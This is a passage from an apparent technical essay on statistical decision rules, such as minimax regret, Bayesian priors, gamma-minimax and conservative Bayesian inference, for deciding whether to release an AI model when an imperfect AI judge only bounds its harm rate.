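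Harms to non-users are a subtler problem. Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* studies treatments where one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that their results can be read as shares of a population only if there are no spillovers. Bad medical advice fits this assumption fairly well, since it mostly hurts the person who asked for it, but a scammer with access to the model can defraud people who have never used it.

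As an extreme case, suppose that a few determined people cause all the harm and will get access however few accounts there are. Releasing to 48% of users then brings 48% of the benefit and all of the harm. If the harm rate under full release is 3.60%, the partial release brings 0.96 points of benefit and 3.60 points of harm, for a regret of 2.64 points, which is more than the largest regret from either full release (1.60) or holding (1.46). If limiting access prevents some of the harm, partial release may still help, but the developer would need to know how harm grows with the number of users before choosing the share.

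A single catastrophic event, such as an attack with a weapon that the model helped to build, fits even less well. Suppose full release would make such an event 90% likely, and each user independently has the same small chance of causing it. Release to 48% of users would still make it about 67% likely, and its victims would not be limited to those users. Learning along the way is also less useful, because the catastrophe itself might be the first clear evidence of the danger.

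A developer worried about disasters might prefer to judge each option by a bad outcome, such as the 5th percentile, rather than by the average. Minimax regret can then stop giving guidance. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study a choice between two treatments with outcomes between 0 and 1, where the goal is a high value at a given percentile. For two common ways of collecting data on both treatments, they prove that every decision rule has the same largest regret, 1, so all rules are equally good by this criterion. If only the new treatment needs testing and the percentile for the old one is known, never adopting the new treatment is optimal when the known value is above 0.5, and always adopting it is optimal when the value is below 0.5, regardless of the data. These results allow for every possible distribution of outcomes,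 so a developer who can credibly rule some out may do better.

### Adding sampling error

Because the flag rate comes from a sample, an unlucky draw may lead the developer to hold back a good model or release a bad one. Statistical decision theory accounts for this by averaging a rule's regret over the samples that could occur. For a choice between two actions, Manski showed that this average, the expected regret, equals the probability of choosing the wrong action multiplied by the loss from doing so. If a rule has a 10% chance of releasing a model that is 1 point over the threshold, its expected regret for that model is 0.1 points.

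The certification test in the previous section limits the chance of passing a bad model to 5%. Manski objects that hypothesis tests conventionally allow a 5% chance of one error and a 10–20% chance of the other, with no good reason for the difference and no attention to how serious each error is. The minimax regret rule instead takes into account both errors and how serious they are.

In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) explain most clearly what minimax regret then recommends. In their setting, a policymaker has an estimate with normally distributed errors and a known standard error σ. Even without sampling error, the quantity that matters could differ from what the estimate measures by up to a known amount k. For the developer, the estimate is the midpoint of the harm-rate range and k is half the range's width, or 1.53 points. This match is approximate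 because the width changes slightly with the flag rate, but it is close enough to show how the result works.

If k is at most √(π/2) times σ, or about 1.25 standard errors, the best rule uses only the estimated midpoint of the range, not its width. The developer releases the model to everyone if the midpoint is at or below the threshold and holds it otherwise. In the example, this would apply if the judge had labelled about 300 outputs or fewer, though the normal approximation is rough with so few flags.

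If k is larger than that, one optimal rule has a middle zone. Let M be the estimated midpoint. The developer releases to everyone if M is more than k* below the threshold and to nobody if M is more than k* above it. In between, the share is

(τ − M + k*) / (2k*)

where k* is the positive solution of

k* = k × [1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)]

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term in square brackets is the probability that sampling error moves the estimate by less than k*. With 10,000 judged outputs, σ is about 0.21 points and this probability is almost 1, so k* is practically equal to k. The middle zone then covers midpoints from 0.47% to 3.53%, and the formula gives a share of 48%, as before. With 500 judged outputs, k* is 1.21 points and the zone shrinks to between 0.79% and 3.21%. A range centred on 3.3% would still contain the threshold, but the developer would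 hold the model completely.

A developer with less data should make a more definite choice because sampling error already makes the decision partly random, which provides some hedging. Suppose the true midpoint is slightly above the threshold but the true harm rate is at the bottom of the range, so that the model should be released. With a small sample, the estimated midpoint will often fall below the threshold by chance, and the developer will release the model. With 10,000 outputs, this happens much less often. If the true midpoint is 0.3 points above the threshold, a developer who goes by the estimated midpoint will hold the model about 92% of the time, with an expected regret of about 1.13 points. Deliberate randomization restores the lost hedging and cuts the largest expected regret to 0.76 points.

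That 0.76 is k/2, and Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that it doesn't depend on the sample size once the range is wide relative to sampling error. Going from 400 judged outputs to a million therefore doesn't reduce a developer's largest expected regret. The extra data help if the true midpoint is far from the threshold, since they make an obvious mistake less likely. Near the threshold, the developer can lower the largest regret only by narrowing the range.

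Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, had already found the same pattern in a much broader class of problems, where the data can include many measurements and many kinds of assumptions can limit the unknown quantities. Yata's rule combines the measurements into a single weighted sum and randomizes only if the range of possible effects is wide relative to sampling error. He applies it to a programme in Burkina Faso that built schools in 132 of 293 nominated villages, chosen by a score. He asks whether to build schools in the top 20% of the villages where the programme had not built one. Nobody had observed the effect of a school in those villages, so he assumed that average enrolment changes only gradually with the score. For a plausible range of limits on how fast it changes, the rule implied that the new schools would not be worth their cost.

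Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a Colombian programme that paid for students to attend college. They ask whether the government should raise the test score needed to qualify, using increases modelled on ones that later took place. They estimate that a higher cutoff would cause a loss of about $6,350 per affected student. For the largest increase, the rule recommends keeping the old cutoff when k is $4,079. When k is $12,237, it recommends raising the cutoff with a probability of 24%, even though the estimate is clearly negative. The probability is 0 in five of the nine cases they consider. The researchers admit that the limits behind k are ad hoc and that applying the theory took several leaps of faith.

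### Choosing among minimax regret rules

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the range is wide enough relative to sampling error, infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret, including the rule with the middle zone. Another, from earlier work by Stoye and Yata, replaces that rule's straight line with a smooth curve and randomizes for every estimate. Any weighted average of these two rules is also optimal.

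In the running example, both rules give a share of about 48%. They disagree when the midpoint is far from the threshold. Suppose the estimated midpoint is 4% and k is still 1.53 points. The estimated range runs from 2.47% to 5.53%, so every harm rate in it is too high. The developer would hold the model under the straight-line rule but release it to about 5% of users under the smooth rule, which would be hard to explain to those users.

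Among the rules that make the largest regret as small as possible, Montiel Olea and colleagues choose the one that randomizes over the smallest set of estimates. Within a broad class of rules, this is the straight-line rule. In their worked example, it also has a lower worst regret than the smooth rule at almost every possible value of the average that the data estimate. This seems a good reason to prefer the straight-line rule, but it is not part of the minimax regret criterion, which ranks the two rules equally.

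Qiu and Stoye describe randomization as perhaps controversial. The mathematics is the same whether the developer releases the model to 48% of users or holds a lottery with a 48% chance of releasing it to everyone. In practice the two are very different, because after a lottery the developer has either released the model to everyone or withheld it completely, and could face the full regret of 1.60 or 1.46 points. For open weights only the lottery is possible, and few regulators would accept one as the reason for publishing a dangerous model. A developer that refuses to hold a lottery can instead use the midpoint rule, which has a higher expected regret.

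### Dependence on the menu

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between two others, even if nobody chooses the new option. Suppose the developer in the example must choose between releasing the model to everyone and holding it. A colleague then proposes a wider release with fewer restrictions on use. It would be worth 2.0 points if the harm rate is at L and −3.0 points if it is at U. The best option at L is now the wider release rather than the original one, so the regrets change:

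| Option | Value at L | Value at U | Regret at L | Regret at U | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Original release | 1.46 | −1.60 | 0.54 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Wider release | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If each option's value is linear in the harm rate, its largest regret is always at one end of the range, so checking L and U is enough. Before the wider release was proposed, the developer would have held the model. Now it should choose the original release, even though the values of holding and of the original release have not changed and the wider release is not a serious candidate.

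Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin doesn't have the problem in this example, because the worst outcomes of holding and of the original release are 0 and −1.60 whatever other options are available. Partial release doesn't remove the problem either. With all three options available, the best mixture gives the original release to 65% of users, up from 48% before, and nothing to the rest, even though nobody gets the wider release.

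This could be a serious weakness in a company where some people want to release the model and others don't. Anyone in favour of release could propose an ambitious version that has no chance of approval to make holding look worse. In the example, adding any option worth more than 1.60 points at L would rule out holding.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the wider release, if it is a real possibility, changes what the developer gives up by holding. At a harm rate of 0.54%, adding that option raises the loss from holding from 1.46 points to 2.0. Regret is supposed to measure how far the developer falls short of the best available option, so it should change when the best option changes.

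Manski's general approach supports this reply, though he doesn't discuss this example. He favors consequentialist decision theory, which starts with the available actions and judges them by their results, over axiomatic theory, which starts with conditions that a pattern of choices should satisfy. On the consequentialist view, breaking an axiom about menus isn't automatically a mistake, because the decision-maker is trying to get good results rather than to choose consistently across hypothetical menus.

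This reply is only partly convincing, because it explains why holding now has a larger regret but not why that should change how holding compares with the original release. Switching from holding to the original release still gains 1.46 points at L and loses 1.60 at U. Tuesday's proposal gives no new information about that trade to a developer who thought it was a bad one on Monday.

A developer that uses the rule can limit how much unchosen options affect the decision by fixing the list of options before it sees the test results and leaving out any it would not be willing to carry out. It can also check whether removing any of the unchosen options would change the decision. In the example it would, because the two largest regrets were only 0.14 points apart.

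## Bayesian expected loss with a single prior

Under Bayesian expected loss, the developer assigns probabilities to the possible harm rates and picks the action with the smallest average loss under those probabilities. The worst-case and minimax regret rules don't use probabilities, so a harm rate of 3.60% counts fully in both calculations even if the developer thinks it is barely possible.

These probabilities can come from a prior on the judge's accuracy. Once the flag rate is known, the correction formula turns each pair of sensitivity and specificity into a harm rate, so probabilities for the pairs give probabilities for the harm rates. In the general version that Manski gives, the decision-maker chooses the action a that maximizes

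∫ w(a, s) dπ(s)

where w(a, s) is the value of the action if s is the true state of the world, and π is the decision-maker's probability distribution over the possible states. For the developer, a state is a harm rate.

### Two kinds of loss

Averaged over the possible harm rates, releasing the model is worth b − c × E[θ] per output, where E[θ] is the mean harm rate. Releasing is therefore at least as good as holding when

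E[θ] ≤ b/c = τ

With a single prior, the release decision depends only on the mean harm rate. If the developer considers every harm rate between 0.54% and 3.60% equally likely, the mean is 2.07% and releasing is worth −0.03 per output on average, so the developer withholds the model. Releasing to half of users is worth half as much as releasing to all of them, so unless the mean is exactly 2%, the best choice is to release to everyone or to nobody.

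Sometimes the size of the excess matters less than whether there is one. For example, a contract might impose the same penalty for any harm rate above 2%. Let C_exceed be the cost of releasing a model that is over the threshold and C_hold the cost of holding one that is under it. If P(θ > τ) is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the expected losses are

release: P(θ > τ) × C_exceed

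hold: [1 − P(θ > τ)] × C_hold

Releasing has the smaller or equal loss when

P(θ > τ) ≤ C_hold / (C_hold + C_exceed)

If the loss from releasing a model that exceeds the threshold is ten times the loss from holding a model needlessly, the ceiling on the probability of exceeding the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. With a flat distribution over the range, that probability is 1.60/3.06, or 52%, so the developer holds the model. If the lower bound stayed the same, the upper bound would have to fall to about 2.15% before the developer could release the model. A higher loss ratio lowers the ceiling and brings the rule closer to the worst-case rule.

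The two losses can lead to different decisions. A flat distribution from 0% to 3% has a mean of 1.5%, which favours release under the first loss. But it gives a 33% chance of exceeding the threshold, which is too high for release under the second loss at a ratio of ten to one.

### The case for a prior

One argument for this rule is that it keeps a developer's choices consistent. In 1954 Leonard Savage listed conditions for consistent choice. Manski explains that a decision-maker meets these conditions if and only if their choices maximize expected utility under some probability distribution. One practical benefit is that adding an option can't change how the others compare. In the example of the wider release, a flat distribution makes the original release worth −0.07 points and the wider one −0.50, compared with 0 for holding, so the developer holds the model whether or not anyone proposes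 the wider release.

Manski objects that the distribution in Savage's theory is only a mathematical construct, implied by a pattern of hypothetical choices, and need not have anything to do with reality. Consistency is a reason to have a prior, but not to trust any particular one. For example, a developer who is certain that the judge never makes a mistake can be consistent and still be badly wrong.

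A stronger argument is that a prior lets the developer use evidence too weak to change the range. Suppose people confirm that 300 of the new model's outputs are harmless, and the judge flags three of them. A judge with a specificity of 97.5%, the lower limit of the range, would flag seven or eight on average, and one with a specificity of 99.5%, the upper limit, would flag one or two. Three flags are not unusual enough to rule out either limit at the 5% level, so a developer who works only with the range might leave it unchanged. But three flags fit a specificity of 99% better than either limit, and a Bayesian can give that value more weight.

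The expected-loss rule also accounts for how bad each possibility is. Under the worst-case rule, the developer holds the model back whether the upper bound is 2.1% or 20%. Under expected loss, the 20% bound counts for more, and the developer can choose how much more. If damage grew with the square of the harm rate and the break-even point stayed at 2%, the average loss from release under a flat distribution would rise from 0.03 to 0.26 per output.

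Bayesians also argue that the other rules rely on implicit priors. A developer who follows the worst-case rule makes the same decisions as one who is certain that the judge's sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 99.5%. When the only options are full release and holding, minimax regret leads to the same decision as believing that L and U are equally likely. If following a rule amounts to acting on a prior, the developer might as well state the prior so that others can criticize it.

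This is true of single decisions, since any choice between releasing and holding fits some prior, but it is less convincing about whole rules. In the example, a developer who uses minimax regret holds the model at first but chooses the original release once a colleague proposes the wider one. The first choice implies a mean harm rate of at least 2% and the second a mean of at most 2%, though nobody has learned anything new about the judge. Partial release is even harder to explain with a prior. A developer who releases to some users whenever the threshold falls inside the range would have to believe every time that the mean is exactly 2%. These examples show that minimax regret is not equivalent to using a single prior, though a Bayesian may see that as another fault in the rule.

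### Bayesian networks for cyber risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, proposes an applied version of this approach. It criticizes the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks for working as strict yes-or-no cut-offs, where a model counts as risky above a given capability level and safe below it. The researchers would rather estimate how likely the possible outcomes are, as risk managers in other fields do.

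Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. In their phishing example, the nodes include how convincing the fake messages are, how skilled the attacker is and how often defences catch the messages. Each node has a few possible states, with probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. An algorithm uses new evidence about one node to update the probabilities of the others. The final node could give the probabilities that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. A developer could then compare the probability of intolerable risk with a ceiling such as the 9% above.

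When data are scarce, the initial probabilities come partly from experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as if it came from a data set, with a larger size for a more confident expert. For example, if an expert puts a judge's specificity at 99% with a weight of 200, that estimate would count as much as 200 harmless outputs of which the judge flagged two. Real labels would gradually outweigh the estimate as they accumulated.

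The researchers offer a method rather than a single threshold, and they think society, not statistics, should decide when risk becomes intolerable. They argue that networks can give meaningful results with little data, and they cite uses in shipping and the chemical industry, where disasters are rare. But they acknowledge that experts often disagree about cyber threats, that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand, and that there may not be enough data to inform a complex network. There are also no objective data sets on intolerable risk to validate a network against. A network makes it easier to see where each probability came from, which is an advantage over an unexplained verdict. However, if no evidence bears on a node, its probabilities remain the experts' original estimates.

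### What more flags can't change

The central problem with using a prior for the harm rate is again that different harm rates can produce the same flag rate. The 3.0% flag rate could come from a harm rate of 0.54% and a strict judge, or from a harm rate of 3.60% and a lenient one. A Bayesian multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give the data. Both explanations predict the same flag rate, so that ratio is always 1. A developer who thought the first explanation twice as likely before the test will still think so after a million flags.

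The flags rule out harm rates outside the range, but the prior alone determines the odds among explanations that fit the flags equally well. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, describes how, as the sample grows, the probability distribution for the harm rate approaches the prior for the harm rate conditional on the flag rate. That distribution still covers the whole range, whereas in most statistical problems it would narrow to a single value. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, conclude that a Bayesian decision can therefore depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

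By contrast, developers with different priors will come to agree on the range itself. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that, in large samples, the prior no longer affects conclusions about the set of possible values but still affects conclusions about where the true value lies within it.

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples the Bayesian interval containing the most probable values leaves out part of the estimated range, while the usual confidence interval extends beyond it. With a flat distribution, for instance, the middle 90% of the example's range runs from 0.69% to 3.44%. This interval excludes a harm rate of 3.5%, even though the flags fit 3.5% as well as they fit 2%. A reader who sees only the interval in a summary of the results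 might wrongly think that the test had made 3.5% unlikely.

Gustafson finds that the shape of the distribution can still be useful. In some problems, two data sets can give the same range but different distributions over it, so the data contain information that the range leaves out. This information was minor in his two examples, a medical trial in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment and a study of genes and environment. The judge example has no such extra information, because each flag rate gives a different range.

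He found a larger benefit from using the prior to weight the values in the range. On average, the resulting distribution was about 12% higher at the true value than a flat distribution in the first example, and about 21% higher in the second. But he generated the true values from the same prior he used in the analysis, so these are the gains a developer could expect if the prior were right. They don't show whether a wrong prior would help.

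### Two flat priors

A neutral prior does not remove the problem for a developer with no strong views about the judge, because the result depends on which quantities the developer treats as uniformly distributed. If the prior is flat over the harm-rate range, the mean harm rate is 2.07% and releasing is worth −0.03 per output on average, so the developer holds the model. If the prior is instead flat over sensitivities from 70% to 95% and specificities from 97.5% to 99.5%, with the two independent, the mean harm rate is about 1.86% and releasing is worth 0.07 per output on average, so the developer releases the model.

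The means differ because few pairs of sensitivity and specificity produce the highest harm rates. If a judge's specificity is 99.5%, the implied harm rate is 3.60% at a sensitivity of 70%, but only 2.65% at a sensitivity of 95%. Harm rates between these two figures make up 31% of the range, but only 17% of the pairs produce them. *A Bayesian analysis of binary misclassification* (Bollinger and van Hasselt, 2017) similarly finds that several reasonable priors on error rates make some parts of the range more likely than others.

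Neither prior is more neutral than the other, because a flat distribution over either the harm rate or the judge's accuracy implies an uneven distribution over the other. A third developer might give equal probability to each doubling of the harm rate, so that 0.6% to 1.2% is as likely as 1.2% to 2.4%, which gives a mean of 1.61% over the same range. More flags won't settle the disagreement among these developers, even if each starts with a prior that is neutral by their own standard.

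The second calculation also needs a prior for the harm rate before the test. If the developer thought all harm rates from 0% to 100% equally likely, the mean would be 1.87% instead of 1.86%. If the developer gave each doubling of the harm rate equal probability and kept the flat prior on the judge's accuracy, the mean would be 1.55%.

If the loss from each error is fixed, the choice between the first two priors may not matter. The flat prior on the judge's accuracy gives a 44% chance that the harm rate is over 2%, and the flat distribution over the range gives 52%. Both are far above the 9% ceiling. If the two errors had equal losses, the ceiling would be 50% and the priors would again lead to opposite decisions.

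### Where a better prior could come from

A Bayesian can reply that nobody should use a flat prior when real knowledge is available. People who have worked with the judge may have good reason to think it rarely raises false alarms. Jackson and colleagues list several established procedures for collecting such opinions. One, Cooke's method, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

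The release decision could depend on a small difference between experts' estimates. If the specificity range is split at 98.5%, and all values within each half and all sensitivities are treated as equally likely, the mean harm rate is 1.25% for the lower half and 2.47% for the upper half. The developer should therefore release the model only if the probability that specificity is in the upper half is no more than 61%. An estimate of 55% would favour release, but 65% would favour holding the model back. Few people can judge an AI model's accuracy that finely, and a good record on other questions doesn't show that they can. Elicitation would be more useful if the experts agreed on a figure well below or well above 61%.

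Past measurements are a less subjective source for the prior. Suppose the developer has checked the same judge on many earlier models and found specificities spread evenly between 97.5% and 98.9%. If the new model is like the earlier ones, that spread can serve as the prior. It gives a mean harm rate of about 1.5%, which favours release. But the judge's accuracy on the new model may differ from its accuracy on all the earlier ones. Fiedler's judge was about four times as informative on one model's answers as on another's, so records from only two or three models would be a poor guide. Using the record still requires an assumption about how similar the models are, but that is easier to discuss than a guess about the judge.

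Another option is to add a second judge instead of relying on a strong prior. Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, examines a method that applies two imperfect tests to two groups with different rates of the condition. If the tests make independent errors and are equally accurate in both groups, the data are enough to estimate both the rates and the tests' accuracy. In one of his cases, with 2,000 people and an overall rate of 30%, the typical error in the estimated rate was about 12 percentage points when the groups differed by 10 points, and about half that when they differed by 20.

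A developer could create a large difference between the two groups by using ordinary prompts for one and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers for the other. However, judges may well behave differently on the two kinds of prompt, and two AI judges may miss the same harmful answers. Gustafson warns that if the groups are too similar, the prior can have considerable influence even in large samples.

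Human labels on the new model's outputs are more reliable because they provide information that the flags lack. In the earlier example, the judge flagged three of 300 outputs that people had confirmed were harmless. For a developer who started with the flat prior on sensitivity and specificity, this result raises the mean harm rate from 1.86% to about 2.12% and changes the decision from release to hold. The prior matters most when labels are scarce, and with enough labels on both harmful and harmless outputs, developers with different priors would reach similar conclusions.

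The remaining reply is to disclose the prior. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated range and information about the conditional prior alongside any Bayesian interval. *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) presents a method designed to let analysts efficiently check how much their priors affect the results. In the running example, the developer could publish the 61% figure so that a regulator could see what they would have to believe to support release.

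This makes the disagreement clear but doesn't resolve it. A developer that wants to release the model can still choose the flat prior that favours release and describe it honestly. That would be harder if the prior were fixed before running the judge, or if someone with no stake in the release chose it. A more cautious developer could use several priors and check whether they all lead to the same decision.

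Christensen and colleagues instead recommend a prior only for what can be learned from the data, which here is the flag rate. The developer would calculate the largest regret from releasing and from holding at each plausible flag rate, average each over those rates, and choose the action with the smaller average. This accounts for sampling error without assigning probabilities within the range, but the developer has to accept minimax regret for everything the flags can't determine.

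## Sets of priors and weighted bounds

A developer often knows more than the two ends of a range but less than a full probability distribution. For example, it may think a specificity of 99.5% is unlikely without being able to say how unlikely. Some decision rules for this situation weight the two bounds, and others replace the single prior with a set of priors.

### Weighting the bounds

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed judging each action by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. The developer picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome, which leaves 1 − α for the best. In percentage points of harm rate, releasing is worth τ − U at worst and τ − L at best, while holding is worth 0. The developer therefore releases the model if

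αU + (1 − α)L ≤ τ

An α of 1 gives the worst-case rule. An α of 1/2 compares the midpoint of the range with the threshold. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) notes that minimax regret leads to the same decisions as an α of 1/2 if the decision-maker doesn't randomize. The two rules match only when there are two options. When a colleague proposed the wider release, the minimax regret choice changed from holding to making the original release. A developer who uses Hurwicz's rule with an α of 1/2 would hold whether or not the wider release was an option, because the rule scores each option on its own outcomes.

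In the running example, the weighted average reaches 2% when α is about 0.48, so a developer with any α up to that figure releases the model. Under minimax regret with partial release, 48% was also the share of users who should get the model. To see why, rearrange the condition for a developer who is exactly indifferent:

α(U − τ) = (1 − α)(τ − L)

This is the equation for the partial-release share with α in place of s. Both calculations balance a possible loss of 1.60 points against a possible gain of 1.46. Changing α moves weight between outcomes, while changing s moves users between models. Each answer is how far along the range from L to U the threshold lies.

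The resulting decisions are still very different. A developer with an α of 0.40 releases to everyone, and one with an α of 0.60 releases to nobody. Hurwicz's rule allows a split only in a tie, because releasing to half of users halves both the best and the worst outcome. Cui draws a similar distinction between using a number as a fixed weight, which gives similar people the same recommendation, and using it as a probability of treatment, which doesn't.

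Cui suggests asking the people affected by a decision for their own attitudes to risk. That makes sense for a patient choosing a treatment, but it is harder for an AI model that a scammer could use against strangers, because the strangers have no say in how much weight the developer gives to the worst case.

### Acting on several priors

The two flat priors in the previous section gave mean harm rates of 1.86% and 2.07%. A developer with no good reason to prefer either can keep both and judge each action by its worst expected result under any prior in the set. Statisticians call this gamma-minimax. Releasing gains 0.07 per output on average under the first prior and loses 0.03 under the second, so its worst expected result is −0.03. Holding is worth 0 under both, so the developer holds the model.

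In general, the developer releases only if the highest mean in the set is at or below the threshold. Lim (2026) explains in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that gamma-minimax is the same as Bayesian expected loss if the set contains one prior, and ordinary minimax if it contains all of them. With the two flat priors, the result is close to the Bayesian one. The developer could release the model if the judge flagged 294 of 10,000 outputs instead of 300, whereas the worst-case rule allows at most 189.

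Using regret reverses the decision, even with the same two priors. If the developer compares each action with the best one under the same prior, the largest regret is 0.03 for releasing and 0.07 for holding, so the developer releases the model.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test, called E-admissibility. An action passes if it has the best expected result under at least one prior in the set. Releasing is best if the mean is 1.86% and holding is best if it is 2.07%, so both pass and the test leaves the choice between them open. It does rule out the wider release, which would lose about 0.16 points under one prior and 0.50 under the other.

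Levi also included weighted averages of the priors in the set. One such average has a mean of exactly 2%, at which partial release is as good as releasing or holding, so partial release passes too. Levi allowed the options that pass to be compared further by their worst outcomes, which favours holding. Even without this comparison, a regulator could use E-admissibility to separate releases that no prior in the set supports from those that are a matter of judgement.

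### Averaging over what the data reveal

Christensen and colleagues' method averages over the flag rate and assumes the worst within the range. The developer first describes the remaining uncertainty about the flag rate, using either a posterior (a prior updated with the data) or a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the outputs already judged). For each plausible flag rate, the developer calculates L and U, then the largest regret from releasing (U − τ) and from holding (τ − L), counting negative values as 0. The developer then chooses the action whose largest regret is smaller on average.

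With 10,000 judged outputs, the averages are 1.60 points for releasing and 1.46 for holding, the same as before. But in a smaller test, averaging can change the decision. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 350 outputs, or 2.9%. The largest regrets, in percentage points, are:

| Action | Treating 2.9% as exact | Averaging over a bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Hold | 1.61 | 1.43 |

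A developer who treats the estimate as exact releases the model, while one who averages holds it. If the true flag rate is below 2.9%, the regret from holding can't exceed 2 points, because L can't fall below 0. The regret from releasing keeps growing as the true rate rises above 2.9%.

Christensen and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data when they used 14 randomized trials from various countries to ask whether to offer job training to young people in Germany. Each trial's estimate, minus an allowance for how different its participants were, gives a lower bound on the effect in Germany. The highest of these is the overall lower bound. For young men, a US trial and a Brazilian trial nearly tied for the highest. When two noisy estimates are that close, the larger is, on average, higher than either estimate suggests. Averaging therefore raised the lower bound enough to favour training,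 while treating the estimates as exact favoured no training. For young women, both methods favoured training.

The advantage over full Bayes is that the developer needs a prior only on the flag rate, not on the judge's accuracy, and the choice of that prior soon stops mattering. Christensen and colleagues prove that in large samples any two reasonable priors on the flag rate lead to the same decision.

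The method is more practical than full minimax. Finding the rule that minimizes the largest regret over all flag rates and harm rates usually requires strong assumptions, such as normally distributed errors with a known variance. In 2023, Christensen and colleagues knew of no solution even for a yes-or-no treatment with a yes-or-no outcome when the bounds come from data and the planner can't randomize. Their method needs only a computer and a formula for the bounds. Its guarantee is weaker, because it limits the average of the largest regret across plausible flag rates rather than the regret at each one.

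The method chooses from a fixed list of options, but the list can include partial release. With 10,000 judged outputs, releasing to half of users has an average largest regret of about 0.85 points, well below that of releasing to all users or holding.

Evidence from economic policy also supports averaging over sampling error. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) simulated a central bank choosing a path for interest rates. Treating the estimates as exact led to a median expected regret almost eight times that of a Bayesian rule when each rate change surprised the public, and three times when the bank announced its plans in advance. These simulations don't test the worst-case half of the method, which Kitagawa and Martinalli treat separately.

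### Robust Bayesian inference

Christensen and colleagues show that their rule is a form of gamma-minimax. Its set of priors combines a single prior for the flag rate with every possible distribution of the harm rate within the range for each flag rate. Giacomini and Kitagawa had used such a set in 2021 for robust Bayesian inference, which reports what the data support under all of these priors at once.

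*SVARs with breaks* (2024) applies the method to models of how shocks spread through an economy and describes two ways to report the results. One is the set of posterior means, which in the running example runs from 0.54% to 3.60%. The other is a robust credible region, an interval that has at least the stated probability under every prior in the set. With 10,000 judged outputs, a 95% region runs from about 0.2% to 4.1%. This region includes the whole range of harm rates plus a margin for sampling error, whereas the interval from a single flat distribution left out rates near both ends of the range.

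Comparing the robust results with those from a single prior shows how much of the apparent precision comes from the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that much of the apparent precision in some economic applications came from the prior.

For a release decision, however, such a large set doesn't offer much of a compromise. The highest mean in it is 3.60%, so gamma-minimax gives the same answer as the worst-case rule. A developer who wants to use some of what it believes about the judge has to shrink the set. One common way is to start with a single prior and allow a limited probability ε that it is wrong and that any harm rate in the range is possible. Starting from the prior with a mean of 1.86%, the highest mean is

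(1 − ε) × 1.86% + ε × 3.60%

This stays at or below 2% if ε is at most about 8%. A developer who doubts the prior more than that should hold back the model from release.

Restricting the set can also create a problem that doesn't arise with a single prior, which is that the best plan before seeing the data may not be the best action afterwards. Lim gives the example of a policy whose effect in a study is equally likely to be −2 or +2. Its effect in the target population can differ from the study's by up to 1, but the decision-maker believes that the difference is zero on average. Suppose a signal about the study's effect is right 90% of the time. Before the signal, planning to approve the policy whatever the signal shows has an expected value of 0 under every prior in the set, the same as rejecting it.

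After the signal, the decision-maker assumes the worst again. Approval then has an expected loss of 2.4 after a bad signal and an expected gain of only 0.8 after a good one. These average to a loss of 0.8, which makes approval look worse than rejection. No single prior in the set gives both the loss of 2.4 and the gain of 0.8, because the first is based on average effects of −3 and +3 in the target population and the second on average effects of −1 and +1.

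Lim argues that decision-makers should act on the worst prior after seeing the data only if beliefs within one range can vary independently of beliefs within the others. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors meets this condition. A developer's set would probably violate it if the developer insisted that the judge's specificity averages 98.5% across all possible flag rates.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

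In conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed by safety engineers, an assessor states a few beliefs that they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that makes the system look worst. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a complete prior tends to include assumptions that the assessor can't justify. When failures are rare, the data may not outweigh those assumptions.

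Their example is a self-driving car whose makers aim for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a fatality. A standard statistical test would require 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident would need 476 million.

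If failures occur during testing, the method can require far more miles than the standard test. For a somewhat stricter safety claim, and with one fatality, the assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles rather than 243 million.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the details of a prior can matter. With a flat prior on a program's failure rate, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed. They then dropped the assumption that the prior is flat within each of three intervals, keeping only the probability it assigns to each interval and assuming the worst case within it. In one version, this raised the requirement to 46,861 tests.

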